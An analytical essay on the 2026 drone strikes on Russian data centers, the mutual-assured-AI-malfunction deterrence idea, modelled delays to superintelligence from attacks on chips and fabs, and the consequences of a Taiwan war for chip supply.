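In October, Ukraine struck back at Russian data centers after recent Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine had disrupted internet access and television broadcasts. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the dates. On October 8, Ukrainian drones hit a data center in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine and many of its taxi, map, email and cloud services. They hit another Yandex site in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on October 11. On October 14, they hit a site in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes that building as still under construction, so much of the capacity Sberbank lost there may not yet have been in use. On October 18, drones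 struck a data center in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but it lost three in four days. People across Russia had trouble paying for things, ordering taxis and finding their way around, and some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings because they couldn't reach their databases. Russia did not use its nuclear weapons in response.

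Most experts quoted in the first two weeks expected repairs to take months or years. Radio Svoboda's *Restoring Yandex's data centers after the attacks will take months* reported on October 12 that replacement equipment alone could take up to half a year to arrive. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the strikes had put Russia far behind in the AI race.

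The gloomiest forecast concerned the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. The Russian science outlet T-invariant interviewed four computing specialists for an article that Meduza published in English as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). The specialists were sure that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered badly. Even if the flames had not reached the machines, they said, soot could have got into the electronics, and cleaning them might take months. Replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years, since Russia has trouble buying them. According to the article, Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

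### What Yandex got back

Many Yandex services were working again within days, according to BFM.ru's *Yandex managed to repair many products and services in just a few days* (2026). By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, the company had restored the main functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *Yandex restores key functions of all its services after attacks on data centers* (2026).

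Yandex also contradicted the specialists about the supercomputers. In an October 26 statement quoted in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), it said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where they would continue training models.

It is hard to know how far to trust either account. The specialists were reasoning from how such buildings are cooled and had not seen the machines. Yandex had seen them, but it has good reason to reassure customers and investors and little reason to tell Ukraine what its drones hit. Yandex would struggle to exaggerate the recovery of maps or email, because millions of users would notice if they were still down, but very few people can check on a supercomputer. Yandex said it was still setting up the machines on October 26, 18 days after the first strike, so even by its own account it lost some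 weeks of training time. It gave no date for their return to full capacity, so the loss may have run to months.

On November 10, Yandex said it could not recover 2.84% of the data that customers had stored in Yandex Cloud, its equivalent of AWS (Karpenko, *Yandex restores access to 99.55% of data on Disk*, 2026). It isn't clear what the percentage is a share of. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) treats it as a share of the data the strikes affected, while Vedomosti's *Yandex reveals how much customer data was lost in attacks on data centers* (2026) describes the loss simply as 2.8% of customer data. If the strikes affected only part of the cloud, the first reading means a smaller loss. Neither reading shows how much the lost data was worth. Yandex blamed badly damaged equipment and customers who had kept no outside backups, and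 said that customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing.

Personal files took longer to come back but seem to have survived. On October 28, Yandex said users could reach 96% of the data on Yandex Disk, its service for storing photographs and documents (Sergeeva, 2026, *Yandex restores access to 96% of data on Disk*). By November 19 the figure was 99.55%. Kommersant's *Yandex restores access to 99.5% of data on Disk after attacks on data centers* (2026) reported that the company had warned users not to assume a file was lost just because it would not open yet.

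At a company event in early December, Alexander Zinchenko, technical director of the Yandex division that runs Disk, said that Disk had lost no data. *Yandex Disk kept all its data after the outage* (Chikalo, 2026) quotes him as saying that 99.9% of files were available, while *Yandex describes its recovery after the attacks on its data centers* (Vedomosti, 2026) gives 99.99%. In a service used by millions of people, that difference could amount to many photographs.

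Yandex had its main services running in three weeks, though outsiders had expected it to need months or years. Amazon at first talked of recovering in a day, but was still mostly offline in the Gulf after six months. The damage may have differed, but so did the companies' options. Amazon could send its Gulf customers to dozens of data centers in other countries, while Yandex, whose main market is Russia, had to run its services there on whatever capacity it had left in the country. Restoring services quickly also doesn't mean that the buildings are repaired. Yandex was still moving computing capacity between sites in late October, and may have much less to spare than before.

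More attacks could undo some of this progress. Vetokhin (2026) writes in *Recovery after the attacks* that mass strikes on Russian data centers continued into November, so more sites may have been hit than the five in October.

### Where the copies were

Ukraine had put copies of critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited what Russia could destroy. To hit those copies with missiles, Russia would have to attack the countries that host them. Ukraine had restricted storing government data abroad, but lifted the restrictions shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

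Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. The government wants an internet that foreign states can't cut off or spy on, and the rule helps with that. It also keeps every copy of the data in a country at war with Ukraine. Fortune quotes Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, as saying that Russia doesn't have enough air defenses to cover such a big country.

The rule doesn't explain all of the damage, though. Russian companies may still keep copies in several Russian cities, and many did. Oraz Durdyev, who heads an association of digital platforms, told state media that Yandex and Sberbank recovered so quickly because their data was spread over separate sites, as reported in Vesti.ru's *Expert explains how Yandex was able to restore data quickly*. Yandex Cloud customers with automatic backups were safe, while others under the same law lost files. But the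 rule did prevent companies from keeping a last backup abroad. If Ukraine had hit all six Yandex data centers instead of three, copies elsewhere in Russia might not have been enough, while a copy in Kazakhstan or China would have been.

Amazon's customers faced much the same problem on a smaller scale. Two zones in one country were too close together to be a safe backup in a war, but customers who had copies in another region could start again. Keeping a copy in another region also protects model weights, as long as their owner can find other chips to run them on.

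### How little of the world's AI was there

None of the data centers hit in 2026 trained the world's leading AI models. The Amazon sites mainly ran ordinary business software. A Kremlin-aligned university cited in the Council on Foreign Relations article estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Martin expects the strikes to make almost no difference to the global AI race.

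A rough calculation supports him. Yandex's three supercomputers had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total when it presented them in 2021. An A100 has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, so the three machines equal about 1,300 H100s. The world's stock of AI chips equals about 20 million H100s and is growing 2.6-fold a year, so new chips add as much computing power as all three machines in a little over half an hour.

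If Ukraine had destroyed all three and set the whole world back by that half hour, the delay would have cost roughly $600 million. This uses the earlier example's values of $1,000 trillion for V and 1% for ρ, which put the cost of each day of delay at about $27 billion. Even $600 million is too high, because the rest of the world isn't waiting for the models Yandex trains. Russians don't depend entirely on them either, since they can download Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are better than anything trained in Russia. But Russia still needs chips to run those models, so losing data centers may hurt it more as a user of AI than as a developer.

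The strikes also left intact the means to replace the lost computing power. No drone hit an advanced chip factory, and companies in the United States and Asia kept producing new servers. Amazon's customers found capacity in other countries because they were a small part of Amazon's business and those countries were not being bombed. A company that lost its main training site would have a harder time, because few places have that much idle computing power. In a war between the leading AI powers, the other large sites might also be damaged.

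## A campaign against a superpower's chips and data centers

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China could keep each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that tries to become the only one with superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might start with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centers.

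The three consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage because data centers are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy, and that governments should strengthen it. If neither country can reach superintelligence alone without provoking an attack, both have reason to go slowly and agree on terms, which would leave more time for safety research.

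Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents expect when the United States is in the lead and China threatens sabotage. He multiplies the probabilities of three steps. First, China has to expect that American artificial superintelligence (ASI) would leave it nearly powerless (70%). Second, it has to attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%). Third, the United States has to back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

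The first two steps give a 42% chance that China attacks and causes a delay of six months or more. The same figures give a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome is a war between nuclear powers. It counts as a failure in a forecast of whether MAIM "works", as do the cases in which nothing happens.

China may hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up quickly by other means. It may also never see an obvious moment to act, because an AI project has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country can add chips a few at a time, and no single shipment looks worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford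 and Delaney are more doubtful about the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They warn of confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, with far less clarity about the rules.

States have often started wars to stop a rival from becoming too strong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would do so here, including that superintelligence is still theoretical. It is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But a government might take the risk if the rival's AI were plainly in an intelligence explosion, meaning that AI was improving AI faster and faster. The paper also questions whether anyone could eliminate a rival's AI program.

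### What happens when most of the compute is still to come

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long such an attack would delay the United States or China. It begins with a milestone, such as superintelligence, and an estimate of the effective compute needed to reach it. Effective compute combines the number and speed of the chips with the quality of the software. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the computing, their effective compute doubles with the same chips.

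The strike model then combines three forecasts: the growth of the world's compute, each country's share of it and how much of that share sits in the largest sites, and software progress. China's share falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States has by then closed off some of its imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad. The software forecast is taken from the work of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Software improves more slowly in it when compute is scarce, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run the AI that comes up with them. The model removes some of a country's compute to estimate how much later that country reaches the milestone.

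The attacks come in three sizes. A minimal attack hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. A medium attack hits both. In a maximal attack, the attacker also keeps destroying new data centers as they open.

Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute has very little effect as long as the country keeps building. To see why, suppose that the country needs a certain amount of compute to reach its goal, that its compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent pace, and that its software doesn't improve. The table shows how long the destruction would delay the country, depending on when it would otherwise have had enough compute.

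| When the country would have had enough compute | 90% of its existing chips destroyed | 90% of its new chips never made | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already has enough | 8 months | No delay | 29 months |
| In one year | 4 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| In three years | 3 weeks | 28 months | 29 months |

In three years' time, the country would have had nearly 18 times its present compute. Losing nine-tenths of what it has today is then a small loss, and it makes up the difference in three weeks. Losing the fabs has the opposite pattern. It does nothing to stop a country that already has enough chips, but it is devastating to one that was counting on chips nobody has made yet. (The third column assumes that production stays at a tenth of the planned level throughout. A rich country would have rebuilt some fabs within a few years, so the longer figures are probably too high.)

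The strike model, which includes software, produces the same pattern. The longest delay from losing the fabs is nearly ten times the longest delay from losing data centers alone, but only an early attack would cause it, and an early attacker has little evidence that superintelligence is near. By the time a government has seen powerful models and concluded that the danger is real, most of the compute its rival needs may already be running. The attacker would also cut off chips to much of the world economy, a far larger loss than the delay to AI.

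A medium attack doesn't make the longest delay much longer, but it works over a wider range of dates. The last column of the table shows why. With a tenth of its chips and production left, the country always has a tenth of the compute it planned, and compute growing 2.6-fold a year takes 29 months to grow tenfold.

Only continued attacks do much better. If a country has lost nine-tenths of its chip production and then loses nine-tenths of what it installs, it gets about 1% of the new compute it planned. At the same growth rate, a hundredfold increase would take nearly five years. Such a campaign would also be the hardest to end by negotiation, because the attacker would have to keep bombing as long as its rival kept building.

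The results suggest that an attack would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If it came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay would be at most three years in every scenario. Even that would require hitting several dozen sites in the territory of a nuclear power, whereas Ukraine's October campaign hit five, against a much weaker AI industry. The campaign would be especially hard for the Chinese military, because the United States has far more data centers and China is less able to strike at long range. China would also damage its own chip supply, because it still depends on imports.

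### Giving the surviving chips to one company

A government under attack can take chips from everyone else and hand them to its leading AI company. In the strike model, that company gets nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute and of any built later, and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack.

For example, suppose the leading company has a fifth of the country's compute and uses 37% of it, the model's starting figure, to serve customers. That leaves about 12.6% of the country's compute for its research. If an attack then destroys 90% of all the chips, and nine-tenths of the surviving chips go to the company's research, that research will have 9% of the country's original compute. It will have lost less than a third of what it had before the attack.

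If the attacker destroys only fabs, the company can end up better off. In the same example, its share of the country's existing compute would rise about sevenfold, from 12.6% to 90%. The shortage of new chips would eventually hold the company back, but a blockade meant to slow American AI could speed it up for a year or two.

If a country put nearly all its surviving chips into one project, hospitals, banks and ordinary companies would lose the chips they run AI on. The strike model counts only the delay until superintelligence arrives, but people become rich as millions of businesses put AI to use, and those businesses need compute of their own. The country might reach superintelligence almost on schedule and still be years late in getting much good out of it. In that case, the delay to the AI-enabled future would be longer than the delay in the model. Superintelligence might also end the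 shortage quickly by designing better chips or making models need less compute, though somebody would still have to build the fabs.

### Would the country keep building?

The short delays depend on a government determined to keep to its original construction schedule despite the sabotage. Private investors probably would not do the same. Even Amazon, which could easily afford the repairs, has set no date for reopening its Gulf data centers. Lenders who are nervous about AI spending in peacetime are unlikely to finance rebuilding a data center that an enemy has destroyed. If construction stopped for a year while the government decided what to do, most of the figures in the table would increase by a year.

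The state could pay instead. The $828 billion that five companies plan to spend in 2026 is under 3% of national output. In 1944, the United States spent roughly two-fifths of its output on World War II. A frightened government could therefore find the money, but it would have more trouble finding enough turbines, transformers and electricians in a country under attack.

An attacker might also hit more than compute. Damage to the power grid would leave undamaged chips idle, and a war that killed or scattered skilled people would slow research and rebuilding. The strike model leaves these losses out, so its delays are too short for a wider war. Its delays are too long if AI comes to depend less on large data centers. Delaney thinks the United States might continue underground or spread its training over many sites. AI compute is highly concentrated now, and moving it would take time and money,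 so a country that started only after the first attack might be too late.

Some sabotage would do no physical damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that developers, helped by AI, will improve their security enough to prevent cyberattacks reliably. Even then, a rival could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and the military might hesitate to use the model even if the claim was false. Delaney points out that this would make it harder to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage. It could slow the use of AI in weapons by years, while businesses could keep using the same models if they worried less than generals about hidden code.

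### Osirak and Iran

No state has bombed a superpower's AI industry, but several have attacked nuclear programs, with mixed results. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq responded by starting a secret program to enrich uranium. By one widely repeated estimate, Iraq's nuclear staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the next decade, and its nuclear budget from $400 million to $10 billion. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors found a program larger and more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had realized.

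How much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed. Israel's government believed that the reactor would soon give Iraq a bomb. But Osirak was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction and that the attack made it determined. If so, the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer, and it took a much larger war to stop the program.

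Iran has also reacted to sabotage by pressing on. In April 2021, an explosion cut the power to its enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week, it began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to weapons grade.

In June 2025, first Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and international inspectors could no longer check where it was because Iran had suspended cooperation with them. That stock is somewhat like a file of model weights, since both are portable and contain most of the work that went into making them. In February 2026, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

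Attacked states don't always try again. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help, and as far as anyone knows, Syria never replaced it. Syria was poor, depended on foreign help and probably couldn't have hidden a second reactor. The United States and China, like Iraq in the 1980s, have the money and people to try again, and they have far more of both than Iraq did. They would also have a stronger reason to rebuild, because a data center earns money from its first month, unlike a reactor that might one day produce a bomb.

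The comparison has limits. Anyone who attacked the United States or China would have to fear nuclear retaliation, which Israel did not when it bombed Iraq and Syria. But a nuclear program needs only enough material for a few bombs, while an AI project needs more and more chips as it advances. Destroying the chip supply could therefore do lasting damage even if the country was determined to continue.

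### Faster progress and shorter delays

AI has improved unusually quickly in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dates the speedup to around the summer, and as head of Anthropic he is in a position to know. Whether faster progress would help a country recover from an attack sooner depends on what is causing the speedup.

Suppose a country is one year from superintelligence when it loses nine-tenths of both its chips and its chip production. If progress depended only on chips, the loss would delay superintelligence by 2.4 years. Improving software shortens the delay, and the table shows by how much if software efficiency would normally triple or grow tenfold each year. In the last column, the chip shortage also slows research, which halves the speed of software progress. The growth rates are only illustrations.

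| Yearly gain in software efficiency without an attack | Delay if software progress continues at full speed | Delay if it slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Tenfold | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |

Faster software progress shortens the delay in both columns, but the delay depends more on whether research can continue without the lost chips than on how fast it was going before. If AI systems are doing much of the research, as they increasingly are, losing the chips also means losing much of the capacity to do research. The delay could then be closer to two years than to one, even if progress had been very rapid. The country would still have the methods it had already discovered, so it would not have to start again from the beginning.

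Rapid progress also gives an attacker less time to decide. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from doing a machine learning engineer's job to surpassing human scientists in every field. A government that waited until that period began to take the threat seriously would already have missed the best time to attack the fabs. It would then have to choose between bombing data centers, which would cause a shorter delay than attacking the fabs earlier, and accepting that its rival would be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

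Much smaller interruptions cause much shorter delays. Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction, but not far enough.

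Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to test another proposal from Amodei, that companies wait 60 days or more after training a new frontier AI model before letting it help with AI research. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model, but it is still short because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

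These figures are for a voluntary pause, not an attack. During a voluntary pause, a company keeps its chips and can use them for other research, while its competitors keep going. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that the stock of chips keeps growing, so the company has more compute when it resumes than when it stopped. An attack would take the chips away. But an attack on a single company's main site would resemble Anthropic's delay in that everyone else could continue. If the company's closest competitor was three months behind, wrecking the company's project for a year would delay AI as a whole by only about three months. MAIM therefore requires an attack on a country's whole AI industry, which is a much bigger act of war than the drone strikes of 2026.

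People who want a delay for safety's sake may need more than a few years. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk from superintelligence to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States and China would probably have to agree to it. Bombing would cause a delay of one to three years, and a government that had just lost its data centers would not want to sign an agreement or spend those years working slowly and openly.

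### A delay for one country or for the world

The delay considered so far is the attacked country's, and the rest of the world may not have to wait as long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an attack held up the United States for three years and left China alone, China might reach superintelligence no more than a year after the United States would have. The world would then be delayed by at most a year, but China would have superintelligence at least two years before the United States, which would worry Americans far more than the delay itself.

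China might need longer than that. It has much less compute, and some of its progress may depend on learning from American models. *Against racing to AGI* notes accusations that developers have trained a competing model on another company's outputs, which they can collect by using its service. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have to make more of the advances themselves. If the United States struck back at China's data centers, or if the fabs that supply both countries were gone, neither country would be ready to take over from the other. The world's delay would then last about as long as it took the first country to recover.

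In the earlier example of a future worth $1,000 trillion, with a cost of waiting of 1% a year, a three-year delay costs the world about $30 trillion. Replacing the wrecked buildings and chips would cost much less, around $640 billion for 20 gigawatts of data centers at the price of Amazon's Indiana campus. At these values, most of the harm from a successful campaign comes from lost time, unlike the harm from the strikes in the Gulf and Russia. If the cost of waiting were only 0.1% a year, the same delay would cost $3 trillion, still several times the cost of the data centers.

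If each year of delay reduces the value of the AI-enabled future by 1%, a campaign expected to cause a three-year delay would reduce it by about 3%. If the campaign also had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that permanently ended that future, the expected harm would be about twice as large. Nuclear retaliation is the most obvious way this could happen.

A few years' delay may be too small a punishment to deter anyone. In Drexler's example of two countries and a thousandfold expansion, a country that takes 90% of the resources instead of half gains an extra 0.59. If its rival can only delay it by three years, it loses 0.22 from the delay at a discount rate of 1% a year. It would still come out ahead, counting only resources and assuming that its bid eventually succeeds. At 3% a year, it loses 0.65, slightly more than it gains from the bid.

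MAIM would be a much stronger deterrent if sabotage could stop the bid from ever succeeding. The defender would then stand to lose everything it hoped to gain, and would have good reason to share. But the attacker would have to keep destroying new data centers for as long as its rival wanted to build them, and in the strike model, better software eventually lets the rival succeed anyway. A delay could also matter if it let the attacker catch up, so that the bid no longer led to a 90% share. A country 6 to 12 months behind would need a delay of only about that length, and might prefer a smaller attack to a larger one. Its own chips would also have to survive the response, since a rival that had just lost a year would have good reason to set it back a year in return.

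## A war over Taiwan and its chip factories

Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, an island of 23 million people that China claims. A war there could cut off new chips to nearly everyone, even if it started for reasons unrelated to AI. The Chinese Communist Party has wanted Taiwan since 1949, decades before the island had a chip industry.

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (those that calculate rather than store data), according to Bloomberg Economics. In January 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put its share of "high-end" chips at 97%. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026) quotes Bessent but also cites a forecast of 56% for 2030 from the research firm TrendForce. Much of the disagreement is about which chips count as advanced, and TrendForce includes several older generations. Taiwan's share of AI processors is probably well above 62%, because the Taiwan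 Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the ones that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design, mostly on the island.

Taiwan also does most of the packaging, the step that mounts a processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that data can move quickly between them. Domino Theory's *Taiwanese Packaging Ecosystem Adjusts to AI Boom* puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at 90%. The true share may be lower, since DIGITIMES expected methods similar to TSMC's main one to make up 28% of the world's combined capacity for the two in 2026, which suggests that other companies play a larger role. Still, Nvidia has been shipping wafers from American fabs to Taiwan for packaging, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Scrambles to Bring Advanced Packaging to the US*. Until the United States has enough packaging plants, losing Taiwan would also hold up chips made in Arizona.

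The fabs, in turn, depend on the rest of the world. Their most advanced production lines need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which contain German lasers and mirrors. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) also lists American design software and Japanese chemicals. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and normally stores only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas, its main source of electricity. The fabs also need experienced engineers. TSMC is gathering nearly 7,000 research staff at a single center in Taiwan, and Tung writes that its overseas fabs rely heavily on methods engineers developed in Taiwan.

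### Ten trillion dollars in a year

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios for the Taiwan Strait, ranging from war to a lasting peace. In the worst, China invades and the United States intervenes. The war costs the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output, more than the Covid pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. In another, China closes the air and sea around Taiwan for a year without invading, which costs about $5.9 trillion, or 5.3% of world output.

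| Loss of output in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

War would also reduce output by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan, 10.9% in the European Union, 8% in India and 6.1% in Britain.

The estimates combine shocks to chip supply, trade and financial markets. The chip shortage is usually the largest. A car with one chip missing can't leave the factory, so the economists assume that industries that use chips cut production as much as the chip supply falls. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%. In a war, shipping disruption and Chinese export bans raise the figure to 75% outside China. The estimates also assume that trade between the United States and China stops completely. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy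 Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. For Taiwan, the economists instead took the 40% figure from losses in other modern wars.

Stockpiles could ease the shortage, but the world's loss in a war would exceed 15% if every industry that needs chips stopped completely. The estimates also leave out a ban on Chinese exports of critical minerals and magnets, and they may assume too small a financial shock, given how heavily stock markets depend on optimism about AI. More importantly, the war scenario assumes that the fighting stays in Asia and the Pacific, that neither superpower strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Economics considers the war scenario unlikely and the full blockade even less likely.

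The $10.6 trillion is lost output, the goods and services that people would otherwise have produced that year. Losing 9.6% of a year's output is like the whole world stopping work for five weeks. It would ruin many businesses and leave many poor people hungry. But if production then recovered, the AI-enabled future would not be 9.6% smaller. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, said a conflict could cost more than the Second World War. Even if he is right, the delay to advanced AI would depend less on that cost than on how soon the world could make its chips somewhere else.

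### Three to five years for a fab

C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told analysts in April 2026, as quoted by SemiWiki, that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring to full production. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about that long. Construction began in 2021, and volume production started at the end of 2024, with help from engineers sent from Taiwan. After a war, many companies would try to build fabs at once. ASML sells only several dozen EUV machines a year, so some new fabs would have to wait for equipment.

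Some replacements are under construction. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab and plans to start production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC earnings call* (2026). Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that work on a third had begun. TSMC's second fab in Japan is expected to make advanced chips in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). An Arizona packaging plant could be ready by the end of 2027, according to Wccftech, or in 2028, according to Domino Theory, which expects it to take at least another year to reach good yields, with few defective chips.

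TSMC is expanding even faster at home, though. Wallstreetcn reports plans for 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to have 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and about 80% in 2036. TSMC would therefore be only slightly less dependent on the island if war came in the mid-2030s than if it came in 2030.

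Other companies could make up part of the loss. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute has forecast that in 2029 Taiwan will have 61% of the world's capacity for the newest generations of chips, the United States 16%, South Korea 11%, Japan 7%, Ireland 4% and China 1%. The forecast depends on every company building on schedule, and Intel and Samsung have already delayed some projects.

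Nvidia couldn't quickly move its designs to Samsung or Intel, because engineers fit a design to one company's manufacturing process, and adapting it to another can take a year or more. South Korea and Japan are also close to the fighting, and both host American forces that China might attack. Even without a war, supply is likely to remain tight for about three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, so the surviving fabs would have little spare capacity. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines and must use older equipment, which raises its costs and lowers its yields. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

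By a rough calculation, losing Taiwan's chip production might delay the growth of the world's AI compute by about three years. If Taiwan's 62% of production disappeared and fabs elsewhere kept making AI chips at their present rate for four years, the world's stock of AI compute would then be about 2.5 times as large as when the war began. Without the war, it would have reached that size in less than a year at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. The three-year estimate assumes that growth resumes at its old pace after the four years.

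If fabs outside Taiwan expanded as fast as they would have without the war, the delay would be about a year. If just a tenth of AI chip production survived, because packaging had stopped or the fighting had closed Korean ports, the delay would be nearly four years. AI companies could shorten the delay by outbidding phone makers for the remaining production, and better software would shorten it further.

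These figures assume that the chips already in data centers keep working. Large cloud companies generally write off servers over five or six years, but that partly reflects how quickly better chips arrive. If none were arriving, companies would have good reason to keep the old ones running. Even after the October drone strikes, Yandex planned to keep training models on supercomputers from 2021. At the recent growth rate, about three-fifths of the world's AI chips have been in use for less than a year, so those would still be under five years old after a four-year gap. Some chips would fail, and spare parts would run short, but most of today's compute would probably still be working when the factories were rebuilt.

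It is harder to estimate how much time the world would lose if many of Taiwan's engineers died or couldn't leave. Samsung and Intel have money, EUV machines and decades of experience, yet both have struggled to match TSMC's yields. Without TSMC's engineers, a company might need several more years after building a fab to reproduce TSMC's best process. The world would still have the staff TSMC has trained in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel could keep making slightly worse chips, which would use more electricity for the same work. If TSMC's engineers survived and were free to go where the new fabs were, the company could rebuild much faster.

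### Destroyed, captured or cut off

China might wreck the fabs without aiming at them. Bloomberg Economics notes that many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic centers. Stray missiles could hit a fab, and cyberattacks could cut off its power and water. A fab with burned-out clean rooms and broken lithography machines would need the full three to five years.

If China captured the fabs intact, it would still have trouble running them. ASML and TSMC can reportedly switch off the most advanced machines remotely, and China would soon need foreign parts and chemicals that the fabs' suppliers would refuse to sell. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained American foreign policy, called the captured industry a "hollow prize" in a 2024 report. Chinese engineers could take the machines apart to learn how they work, but copying something as complicated as an EUV machine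 would take years. For everyone else, captured fabs would at first be as useless as destroyed ones, but they could resume production sooner after a peace settlement, because restarting a machine is much quicker than building another.

That difference matters for a 2021 proposal by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, which McKinney recalls in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). They suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking equipment if China invaded. If the threat worked, there would be no war and no delay, but if it failed and Taiwan carried it out, an interruption that might have ended with the war would last for years afterwards.

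A blockade could leave every fab intact. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's stocks of chips to run out within weeks and says that idle fabs could take months to resume exports. An advanced chip spends about three months going through a fab, so a plant that restarted empty would have nothing to ship for at least that long. On the same assumptions as before, a year-long blockade followed by six months of restarting would delay the growth of compute by about a year. A blockade would probably last less than a year, because somebody would break it or the costs would force a deal. It could also turn into a war that destroyed the fabs.

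### Do chips keep the peace?

Bloomberg Economics reasoned from an earlier version of its model, published in January 2024, that a crisis costing $10 trillion would hurt all sides so badly that they had a strong incentive to avoid one. The American diplomat Michael DeSombre made a similar argument in October 2026. According to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026), he called the Chinese leader Xi Jinping a "rational actor" and said that deterrence and the prospect of severe repercussions would stop Beijing from acting.

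Pham and Scholten think the total amount of trade matters less than what countries trade. Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies in the Second World War partly for their oil fields, which it could run itself. TSMC's fabs are a poor target because, unlike the oil fields, they depend on companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States to keep running. Each of these companies is a chokepoint, an irreplaceable supplier of something essential.

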